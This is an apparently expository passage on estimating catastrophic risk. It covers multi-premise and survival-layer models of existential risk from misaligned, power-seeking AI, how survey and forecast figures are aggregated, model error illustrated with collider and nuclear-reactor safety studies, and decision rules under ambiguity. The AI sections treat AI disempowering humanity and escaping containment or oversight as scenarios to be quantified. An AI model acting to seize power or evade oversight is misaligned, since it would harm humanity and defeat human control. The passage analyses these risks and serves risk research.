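The multiplication is sound, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) holds however closely A and B are connected. The error is in the conditional probabilities. A world in which companies have already deployed misaligned systems that did a trillion dollars of damage is probably one where regulators are weak and the technical problem is hard, and the conditional probability of the next premise should reflect that.

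People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case a longer list of premises produces a lower answer. If nobody gives any premise more than 90 percent, the final probability can't exceed about 35 percent with ten premises or 12 percent with twenty, whatever the subject.

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, people might deploy dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith accepts that this makes his product a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two.

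Critics thought this correction was far too small. One reader of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* said that 5 percent means about 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". Nate Soares, another reviewer, objected that the risk might be more naturally *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of several failures would be enough. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argued that asking how humanity might fall into catastrophe, instead of how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, biases readers towards low estimates. Someone who tends to answer 50 percent would put the chance of catastrophe at 1.6 percent if asked about six conditions for catastrophe, but at 98.4 percent if asked about six conditions for safety.

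Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong. Some events do need many conditions, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which again gives about 5 percent. This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, since he already knew the answer from the longer version and was trying to be consistent. A stronger test would be to have people estimate both the individual steps and the conclusion directly, and then compare the results.

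### Four layers of protection

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems (oversight). These are layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is the product of each layer's probability of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. Cappelen and co-authors count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, and they look ahead a few thousand years.

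| View | Chance that each layer works (science, ban, alignment, oversight) | Probability of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90, 90, 90, 90 percent | 0.01 percent |
| Moderate optimist | 50, 50, 50, 50 percent | 6.25 percent |
| Believer in alignment | 10, 20, 50, 40 percent | 21.6 percent |
| Believer in a ban | 5, 30, 20, 10 percent | 47.9 percent |
| Pessimist | 10, 10, 10, 10 percent | 65.6 percent |

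The pessimist's probability that each layer will fail is 9 times the strong optimist's, so their probabilities of destruction differ by a factor of 9⁴, or 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that it takes unreasonable confidence to get the risk below about 5 percent. Even someone who gives the first two layers together an 80 percent chance of working must put the chance that alignment or oversight will succeed at 75 percent or more to get the risk down to 5 percent.

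They also consider a hesitant pessimist, who gives each layer a 5 to 25 percent chance. Multiplying the four layers' chances of failure at each end of that range gives a risk of 32 to 81 percent (the preprint mistakenly gives 24 for the lower figure). But this assumes that the layers are either all at their weakest or all at their strongest. If the four values vary independently and uniformly within their ranges, nine-tenths of the results fall between roughly 40 and 65 percent.

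The layers may well depend on each other. Grossi (2025) points out in *What are the odds?* that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half the ways oversight could succeed rely on alignment, the chance that oversight works falls from 50 to 25 percent once alignment has failed, and the moderate optimist's risk is 9.4 percent instead of 6.25 percent. If some of the other ways rely on a successful ban, so that only a third of all the ways remain once both alignment and the ban have failed, the risk is 10.4 percent.

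This does not change the formula. The moderate optimist's 50 percent for oversight was always meant to be conditional on alignment having failed, and Grossi shows that someone who picks 50 percent out of ignorance has probably forgotten that condition. His replacement figures are also based on ignorance, because he divides the methods into equal shares without evidence for doing so. He concedes that this principle of indifference is controversial, and it has the same weakness as even weights in the cube factory.

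Another of his examples is harder to fit into a chain. An accident leads governments to attempt a ban, research funding dries up, and a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. People then try to control it with outdated methods. The attempted ban has weakened oversight, so the probability for one layer depends not only on whether another layer failed but also on how people tried to build it.

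The list of layers may also be incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a fifth layer for "other survival stories", but Grossi sees no way to put a number on it. A fifth layer at 50 percent would halve the moderate optimist's risk to 3.1 percent. If that layer contained four separate stories at 50 percent each, the risk would be 0.4 percent.

The philosopher Leonard Dung concluded that a calculation from survival stories gives only an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that they have overestimated by much. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party, where illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most of the reasons for staying away. The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is, because people have seen many friends miss parties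 but have never seen a civilization survive superhuman AI.

Dung suggested pairing the survival stories' upper bound with a lower bound from a list of conditions for disaster, which Carlsmith's product provides. The two can't be combined as they stand because Carlsmith's 5 percent covers power-seeking AI up to 2070, while the survival stories cover every way AI might destroy humanity over thousands of years.

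### A survey and a simulation

Carlsmith multiplied single estimates, as did Cappelen and colleagues. Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, instead used distributions in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), following the method of the reanalysis of the Fermi paradox. Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 from Open Philanthropy, whose judges stressed that they did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries.

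Bates asked readers of three online forums about a modified version of Carlsmith's premises. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them described themselves as experts to some degree.

| Step, assuming AGI exists and the steps above have occurred | All | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2 percent | 95.1 percent |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8 percent | 75.6 percent |
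| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5 percent | 69.3 percent |
| AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1 percent | 85.9 percent |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0 percent | 75.9 percent |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2 percent | 91.1 percent |
| **Product of the steps** | **18.7 percent** | **29.6 percent** |
| **Direct estimate of the whole risk** | **23.2 percent** | **39.1 percent** |

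He then ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the results were below 3 percent, while about 5 percent of them were 50 percent or higher. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. His headline estimate of 1.6 percent is the *geometric mean of the odds*, which is calculated by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability.

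Bates explains the low result by noting that a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60 percent followed by one of 10 percent multiply to about 1.3 percent, and even a final answer of 100 percent can't raise the product. This explains why most of the simulated results are low. It does not make the expected probability low, because the rare combinations with six high answers raise the average, as in the six-step table.

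### Betting odds follow the arithmetic mean

Several commenters on the essay objected that if the simulated results represent worlds we might be in, the probability of catastrophe is their ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, which is 9.65 percent. One of them pointed out that the risk was above 35 percent in 7.6 percent of the simulations. Those simulations alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35 ≈ 2.7 percentage points to the average, which is more than the headline figure for all the simulations.

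Another commenter, who worked at the FTX Foundation, gave the example of a bet on two coins. The first is fair, and the second is equally likely to have a 2 or a 98 percent chance of heads. The player wins if both land heads. The chance of winning is therefore either 1 or 49 percent, which averages to 25 percent, and someone who played many times with a new second coin each time would win about a quarter of the games. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9 percent. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet earns $5 on average, but a person who believed the 9 percent would expect to lose about $11 and would turn it down.

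Bates held only a weak preference for the geometric mean and said that his main point was the shape of the distribution. In his replies he gave further figures, which show where the 1.6 percent comes from:

| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average the answers to each step, then multiply | 9.7 percent | 18.7 percent |
| Multiply each person's own six answers, then average | 17.3 percent | 2.3 percent |
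| Multiply randomly mixed answers, then average | 9.65 percent | 1.6 percent |

With the arithmetic mean, the simulation gives the same result as multiplying the averages, apart from chance and a few missing answers. This is expected when the steps are independent, so allowing for uncertainty did not lower the expected probability. The fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent comes from the geometric mean, which gives very different answers depending on whether the analyst averages before or after multiplying.

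The arithmetic column also shows the effect of dependence. The average is 17.3 percent when each person's answers are kept together and 9.65 percent when the simulation mixes answers from different people, because a person who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about others. A commenter illustrated this with two forecasters, one who gives each of the six steps a 10 percent probability and one who gives each 99 percent. Their risk estimates are one in a million and 94 percent, which average to 47 percent. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 2.6 percent, because few combinations contain six answers from the pessimist.

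Bates acknowledged that the method is very sensitive to correlation between steps. He found more correlation between the answers than chance would produce, but judged it too limited to change his conclusion, and a version of the model with four steps still gave many low results. These findings support his claim about the shape of the distribution, but they don't justify the average, which the mixing nearly halved.

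The survey also lets us compare respondents' direct estimates of the risk with the products of their six answers, which Carlsmith's three-premise version could not. Averaged by the geometric mean of the odds, the direct estimates came to 23.2 percent and the products to 2.3 percent. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce such a gap, although a few people with extremely low products could account for much of it.

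### Pooling the opinions of forecasters

The geometric mean is easier to justify when the numbers are different people's considered opinions. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher, recommended the geometric mean of the odds as the default for pooling forecasts, citing two large empirical comparisons in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It also fits well with Bayes' rule. Suppose two forecasters put a risk at 1 and 50 percent, and both then see evidence that doubles the odds. Taking the geometric mean of their odds and then doubling it gives a probability of 16.7 percent, and so does doubling first and pooling afterwards. The order matters with the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, which gives 40.6 percent if the forecasts are averaged first and 34.3 percent if they are updated first.

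Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi reanalysis, was a prominent critic of the recommendation. There is a good case for the arithmetic mean when a listener thinks one of the forecasters has the right model but doesn't know which. Her credence is then the weighted average of theirs, as with the two urns. The mismatch with Bayes' rule also disappears, because new evidence should shift her weights towards the forecaster who expected it.

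The geometric mean is also very sensitive to anyone who is almost certain. If nine people put a risk at 10 percent and a tenth person puts it at one in a billion, the arithmetic mean is 9 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7 percent. The lower figure is sensible only if the tenth person has excellent grounds for such confidence. At a commenter's suggestion, Bates removed the highest 10 percent and lowest 10 percent of the answers to each step, and his estimate rose from 1.6 to about 7 percent.

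Sevilla made an exception for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, where he would use the arithmetic mean. Bates's simulated results fall under this exception if they represent different possible worlds. Each result combines six strangers' answers into an opinion that nobody holds, so the results are hardly forecasts. When Bates pooled actual forecasts of the whole risk geometrically, as Sevilla recommends, the result was 23.2 percent.

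### Why the Fermi argument doesn't carry over

In the toy galaxy, using distributions changed the chance of finding no civilizations, which is a convex function of the product, but not the average number of civilizations. In a chain model of a single catastrophe, the product is the probability of the catastrophe, and you need only the average of that probability to make a single bet.

Bates quotes Scott Alexander's example of a coin flip that decides whether the galaxy is crowded or empty. But if the coin instead decides whether the risk of extinction is 3 or 33 percent, as one commenter put it, the overall risk is 18 percent, the average of the two.

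### Finding out which world we are in

Bates's distribution can still matter to someone who can learn more before acting. He compares the problem to buying a house said to have a 10 percent risk of fire each year. A builder then reveals that the risk is 50 percent for houses wired by a certain electrician and 1 percent for all others. The buyer's overall estimate may still be 10 percent, but she now knows to find out who did the wiring before she buys expensive insurance.

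The value of learning one step's true probability depends on whether the steps move together. Suppose that, in the six-step example, a precaution is worth buying only if the risk is above 20 percent. If the steps are independent, learning one step's probability changes the estimate from 1.6 percent to either 0.3 or 2.8 percent. The precaution isn't worth buying at any of these estimates, so the discovery is worth nothing. If all six steps move together, the same discovery changes the estimate from 26.6 percent to either one in a million or 53 percent. Half the time the estimate falls to one in a million, and skipping the precaution saves its whole cost. Bates needed to assume independence for his simulation, but that assumption also weakens his case for research into any single step.

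He recommends studying whether people could contain an AI that tried to take over. His low-risk and high-risk results differed more on this step than on any other, apart from whether somebody would deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task. The containment step also accounts for most of the gap between the experts and everyone else.

But differences of opinion don't necessarily correspond to different possible worlds. One respondent may answer 50 percent because she thinks the outcome depends on unpredictable luck. Another may give the same answer because she thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible, and that research could show which. Only the second answer gives a reason to fund the research. Disagreement about a step may also concern something that governments can change. If AGI is likely to be safe in the hands of a few careful laboratories and dangerous once anyone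 can build it, then the probability for that step depends partly on who gets access, and a policy that restricts access could do more good than a study that estimates the risk.

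## Errors that a reported range leaves out

A range calculated from a model covers only the errors that the model allows for. In the nineteenth century the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which keeps the rock hot, and the true age is about 4.5 billion years, more than a hundred times the top of his range. In 1954 American weapons designers predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Their model had left out the energy that one ingredient, lithium-7, would add.

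Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use these cases to explain why a very small probability of catastrophe deserves suspicion. If a report puts the probability at one in a billion, that figure is conditional on the report's argument being sound, and the chance of a mistake in the argument may be far larger than one in a billion.

### Adding the chance of a mistake

Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

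P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument gives a risk of one in a billion but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk would be one in ten thousand if it was. The second term is then 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The overall risk is about a hundred times the stated one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The total depends heavily on the risk that remains if the argument fails:

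| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Multiple of the stated risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (Ord and colleagues' example) | About 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million | 2 |

The chance that an argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though a miscalculated dose can kill a patient.

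The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Kelvin's theory left out radioactivity, and the bomb designers' model was too narrow. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The probability that an argument is sound is therefore the probability that its theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculation is correct. The usual division into parameter and structural uncertainty does not obviously cover arithmetic errors.

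The correction matters most when the stated risk is tiny. If a report puts a risk at 10 percent, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw can't change the total by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The correction also nearly always raises a tiny estimate, because there is hardly any room below one in a billion, while a moderate estimate could move either way. If someone puts a risk at 5 percent, the correction makes a real difference only if she seriously doubts her argument. Suppose she thinks the argument has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and would put the risk at 30 percent if it were wrong. Her overall figure should then be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 percent.

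### Colliders and the risk if the argument fails

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it would produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and the Moon and stars have survived them. One analysis used this evidence to put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere, which is more than a million times the stated risk.

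The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with data on when planets form and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. Experts had relied on a flawed argument, a possibility the formula accounts for, but the repaired argument supported the same conclusion.

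The Large Hadron Collider raised a similar fear about black holes. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the main analysis of that danger, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). With a figure that small, almost all the risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Ord and colleagues therefore asked how low the risk would have to be if the analysis was flawed. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of destroying the Earth given such a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought that nobody had justified a figure that low,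 and wanted more research before anyone relied on the safety report alone.

They admit that P(X | not A) is the hardest term to estimate. One way to estimate it is to use the credence a person would have without the argument. A strangelet disaster requires that strange matter be more stable than ordinary matter, that a collider can make negatively charged clumps of it, and that the clumps react strongly enough with other matter to grow. Someone who rejects the cosmic-ray argument can still doubt each of these conditions, although her doubts will be rough guesses about poorly understood physics. Another way to estimate the term is to use a separate argument that doesn't share the flaw.

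The term also depends on what counts as a flaw. Ord and colleagues mention a survey that found mistakes in about 11 percent of the statistical results in two leading journals, but most were rounding or copying slips, which seldom overturn a conclusion. An analyst who counts such slips should use a high P(not A) and a low P(X | not A). If she counts only mistakes that would destroy the case for safety, P(not A) should be lower and P(X | not A) higher. Combining the high P(not A) from the first definition with the high P(X | not A) from the second would exaggerate the risk.

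Some critics thought the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. If there is a 90 percent chance that it is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, and a 10 percent chance that the right figure is one in a million, the average is still about one in ten million.

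### A distribution for reactor meltdowns

Reactor engineers, unlike collider physicists, can compare their estimates with a record of accidents. In 1957 a US government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, officials polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody would ever know it exactly.

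The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) used a calculation instead of a poll. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the three-year study. His team drew *event trees*, which start from a failure such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. They also drew *fault trees*, which trace the failure of a system back to its valves, pumps and operators. They assigned probability distributions to the failure rates and combined these distributions by Monte Carlo simulation.

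The team put the probability of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. They thought their probabilities for accidents of various sizes were accurate to within a factor of 5 in either direction. The core-melt estimate implied a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year among the hundred reactors they expected by 1980. Most meltdowns would do little harm, and the chance that one would quickly kill 1,000 or more people was 1 in a million per year.

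These bounds accounted for uncertainty in failure rates much better than for accidents missing from the analysis. The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to a hundred. They left out sabotage because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability. They conceded that they couldn't prove their list of accidents was complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. For failures that start inside the plant, they dismissed any "what if" question outside the event trees as not meaningful. That reasoning assumes the trees are complete, which a sceptic would question.

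### The 1978 review

The Commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, supported the method and wanted regulators to use it more. They couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They found a factor of 5 too small but couldn't say what the right one was. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

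Lewis and colleagues give the example of the rods that stop a reactor's chain reaction. The 1975 team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, when a single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. That probability is one in a trillion if the rods fail independently, and one in a million if one failure in a hundred affects all the rods. The team took the geometric mean of the two, which is one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in two million, roughly 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Nobody believed that the rods were fully independent, so the one-in-a-trillion figure should have had almost no influence on the result.

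They also found that some readers had mistaken the study's medians for means. The two can differ greatly in a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. The table keeps the median at 1 in 20,000 and widens the bounds, taking them to enclose the middle 90 percent of the distribution:

| Error factor in each direction | Upper bound | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 4,000 | About 1 in 12,000 |
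| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 3,800 |
| 50 | 1 in 400 | About 1 in 1,200 |

The expected probability of a meltdown therefore rises tenfold if the error factor should have been 50 instead of 5 and the median was right. But the median may have been wrong too. A report for the power industry, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, judged that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13 and that the mean was most likely 12 times too high. Government reviewers also considered the range too narrow, but they did not think they could tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

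US regulators later moved towards means and full distributions. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals of 1986 adopted mean estimates for comparing risks with its numerical targets. In 1989 the Commission set up a committee to review the draft of a new study of five plants. The study updated and extended the 1975 work and gave distributions for its results. Unlike a median, a mean rises when an analyst admits that a failure rate might be much higher than she thought, but it still averages only the cases in the model. The Commission now combines calculated probabilities with engineers' judgement.

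### The accidents since

In March 1979, six months after the Lewis report, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and operators who misunderstood the problem reduced the emergency cooling. The 1975 study had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that regulators paid too little attention to both. The study was a good guide to the sources of danger, whether or not its overall figure was sound.

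US power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one meltdown in a reactor of the type the study covered. At the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of meltdowns is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is about 22 percent. At the study's upper bound, the expected number is 1.5. One meltdown fits the upper bound better than the central estimate, but it isn't enough to rule out either.

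The worldwide record shows the model's omissions more clearly. The study had expected earthquakes and tidal waves to add little to the risk, but in 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at Fukushima in Japan, and three cores melted. The event trees did include a loss of all mains and backup power, but a tsunami can cause that loss at several reactors at once. Water-cooled reactors have run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, so the central estimate implies an expected 0.75 meltdowns. Four cores have melted, including the three at Fukushima. If these were independent events, the chance of at least four would be below 1 percent. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the total is two, and the chance of at least two is about 17 percent.

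Neither comparison is quite fair. The study covered American plants, and its team warned against using the results for more than about five years because they expected reactors to become safer.

### When the omission makes a risk look too high

A model can also leave out something that prevents disaster. Lewis and colleagues noted that the 1975 study's estimates could be too high because it gave operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

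Carlsmith's chain of premises about AI has a similar gap, because it doesn't represent the order in which events happen. If researchers learn to make AI reliably safe before a dangerous system causes a catastrophe, the later steps never occur. A revised version models whether an AI catastrophe, a solution to the alignment problem, or an unrelated disaster such as nuclear war comes first. It takes the probability of each step and the possible dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk. Their median date for a solution was 2060, a few years after their median date for catastrophe, so a model that used only the medians would always have the solution arrive too late. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution to come first. Drawing the dates at random thousands of times reduced the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

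Each step's probability stayed at its average, so the change came entirely from the model's structure. An analyst who varied only those probabilities would have got a range around 9.8 percent, with no sign that its centre might be wrong.

The lower figure also has problems. Some of the lost probability went to other disasters, so the chance of a good future rose by less than the figure fell. The model also assumes that a single discovery would remove the danger completely. Finally, respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution when they estimated how likely AI was to be misaligned, in which case the revised model counts that possibility twice.

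### Several models, wider bounds and a list of omissions

Analysts can average the results of several models, weighting each by their credence that the model is right. Lewis and colleagues accept this method but note that it works only if the list of models is complete. An analyst who can't complete the list can add an entry for "none of these" with a separate guess at the risk, which gives Ord and colleagues' formula.

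Extra models or arguments help most when they would fail for different reasons. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three layers. The first was that black holes should decay at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped charged black holes produced by cosmic rays. If they are both stable and neutral, the survival of very dense stars shows that they would grow too slowly to matter. If each layer had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But if there were a 1 in 10,000 chance of a single mistake that undermined all three, the chance of all three failing would be at least 1 in 10,000. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other people repeat the calculations independently, and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

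They also suggest testing a model against smaller, more common accidents. The reactor team did some of this and found that their estimates for individual safety systems closely matched the available records. Such a test can reveal inaccurate failure rates, but it is less likely to reveal a rare cause, such as a tsunami, that disables several systems at once.

Widening the bounds is simpler, but somebody has to decide by how much. The 1975 team tried a version of this when they added to each category of radioactive release a tenth of the probability of neighbouring categories. Although this raised the overall risk estimate, Lewis and colleagues called it "plain wrong" and remarked that there would have been an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. They preferred bounds to a single figure where data were poor, but warned that very wide bounds are useless. A range from one in a trillion to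 one in a million would not have helped anyone decide whether the control rods were safe enough.

Lewis and colleagues also wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge without pressure to quantify everything. A list of omissions lets readers make their own corrections. A reader who thinks that saboteurs have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of melting a given reactor's core can add this to the study's 1 in 20,000 and get 6 in 100,000, but only if she knows that the study left out sabotage. The main report explains the omission, but the summary, which far more people read, doesn't mention it. No list can include accidents that nobody has thought of, so readers still have to judge how likely the analysts are to have missed something important.

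## Ranges treated as sets of probabilities

An analyst who admits that her model may be wrong still has to guess how likely that is and how high the risk would be if it were. Some philosophers and economists think that evidence can be too thin to justify such guesses. On their view, "between 10 and 50 percent" may describe a credal set, a set of probabilities that has no weights and therefore no average. A decision maker who holds one needs a rule that doesn't rely on an average, and that rule may lead her to buy a precaution she would otherwise decline.

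### Evidence that leaves the number unchanged

The philosopher Karl Popper's "paradox of ideal evidence" compares an untested coin with a tested one. Someone may give heads a probability of 1/2 before she has seen any tosses, and still give 1/2 after about half of 1,000 tosses have landed heads. Her number hasn't changed, even though she has learned a great deal. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill argue in *Climate Change Assessments* that only the later figure is based on evidence, and that giving 1/2 to the untested coin takes a leap of faith.

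A person who uses single numbers can reply that resilience already captures the difference, because a single toss would change her estimate much less after the 1,000 tosses than before them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but notes that resilience gives her no reason to prefer a bet on the tested coin, because both bets have the same expected value. If that preference is reasonable, choosing by expected value must sometimes be wrong.

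### Bets on an urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, made the case with bets that seem reasonable but fit no probabilities at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays the same prize:

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
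|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III. Let r, b and y be a person's probabilities for the three colours. Preferring I to II implies that r is greater than b, but preferring IV to III implies that b + y is greater than r + y, and so that b is greater than r. No probabilities satisfy both conditions, so no way of weighting the urn's possible contents can explain the choices.

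*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes such behaviour as deliberate and orderly. People act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, though they don't expect the worst. Savage was among those who still behaved this way after reflection, even though his own theory forbids it.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied by adding a coin toss. Suppose one package gives the player bet I on heads and bet IV on tails, and another gives bet II on heads and bet III on tails. With either package, the player has a 1/2 chance of winning whatever the colour of the marble. Someone with the usual preferences would rather have the first package however the coin lands, even though both offer the same chance of winning. A defender of the preferences can answer that the coin changes the problem, because it removes the unknown chances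 that made II and III unattractive.

People may also avoid the unknown colours because they suspect a trick, since whoever offers the bet may know something about the urn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work showing that such suspicion can lead people who use ordinary probabilities to make the same choices. It also cites experiments in which this pattern was rarer than researchers usually assume. If suspicion explains these choices, the urn is a poor guide to decisions about earthquakes or the climate, where nobody has arranged the odds against the decision maker.

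### From a set to a choice

In the earlier example, the catastrophe causes a loss of 100, so probabilities from 10 to 50 percent give expected losses from 10 to 50 without the precaution. A precaution costing 5 would be worth buying at every probability in the set, and one costing 60 would be worth buying at none. If it now costs 40, it is worth buying only at probabilities above 40 percent. A minister who gives the two ends of the range equal weight gets an average of 30 percent, or an expected loss of 30, and declines to buy it.

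The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, studied a rule that needs no weights. *Maximin expected utility* judges each action by its lowest expected utility across the set, and picks the action for which this is highest:

V(f) = min over p in C of EUₚ(f)

Here f is an action, C is the credal set and EUₚ(f) is the expected utility of the action if p is the right probability. The worst expected loss is 50 without the precaution and 40 with it, so the minister buys it. The rule also produces the choices people usually make with the urn. It favors bet I over bet II because the lowest chance of winning is 1/3 with bet I and 0 with bet II, and it favors bet IV over bet III because the lowest chances are 2/3 and 1/3.

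Maximin considers only the worst case. A milder rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected results. If the worst gets a weight of α, the minister counts the expected loss without the precaution as 50α + 10(1 − α). This exceeds 40 only if α is above 3/4, so she buys the precaution only if she is quite pessimistic. With the urn, the rule gives the usual choices if α is above 1/2 and the opposite ones if it is below. Another version averages the worst expected result with the mean one, but calculating that mean already requires putting weights on the probabilities in the set.

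The *smooth ambiguity model* restores the weights openly and then penalizes spread. Bradley and colleagues give it as

V(f) = w₁φ(EU₁(f)) + w₂φ(EU₂(f)) + … + wₙφ(EUₙ(f))

where the w's are weights on the members of the set and φ is a function that makes bad expected results count more than in proportion. Suppose that the minister gives 10 and 50 percent equal weight and squares each expected loss. Doing without the precaution then scores 0.5 × 10² + 0.5 × 50² = 1,300. A certain cost of about 36 has the same score, because 36² is roughly 1,300, so the precaution is worth up to about 36. She would still decline it at 40 but would buy it at 35, which someone who used the average would refuse to pay.

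The table gives the most that a person should pay for the precaution under each rule. Where a rule needs weights, the two ends have equal ones:

| Rule | Known risk of 30 percent | 25 to 35 percent | 10 to 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Squared expected loss | 30 | 30.4 | 36.1 |
| Weight of 3/4 on the worst case | 30 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Maximin | 30 | 35 | 50 |

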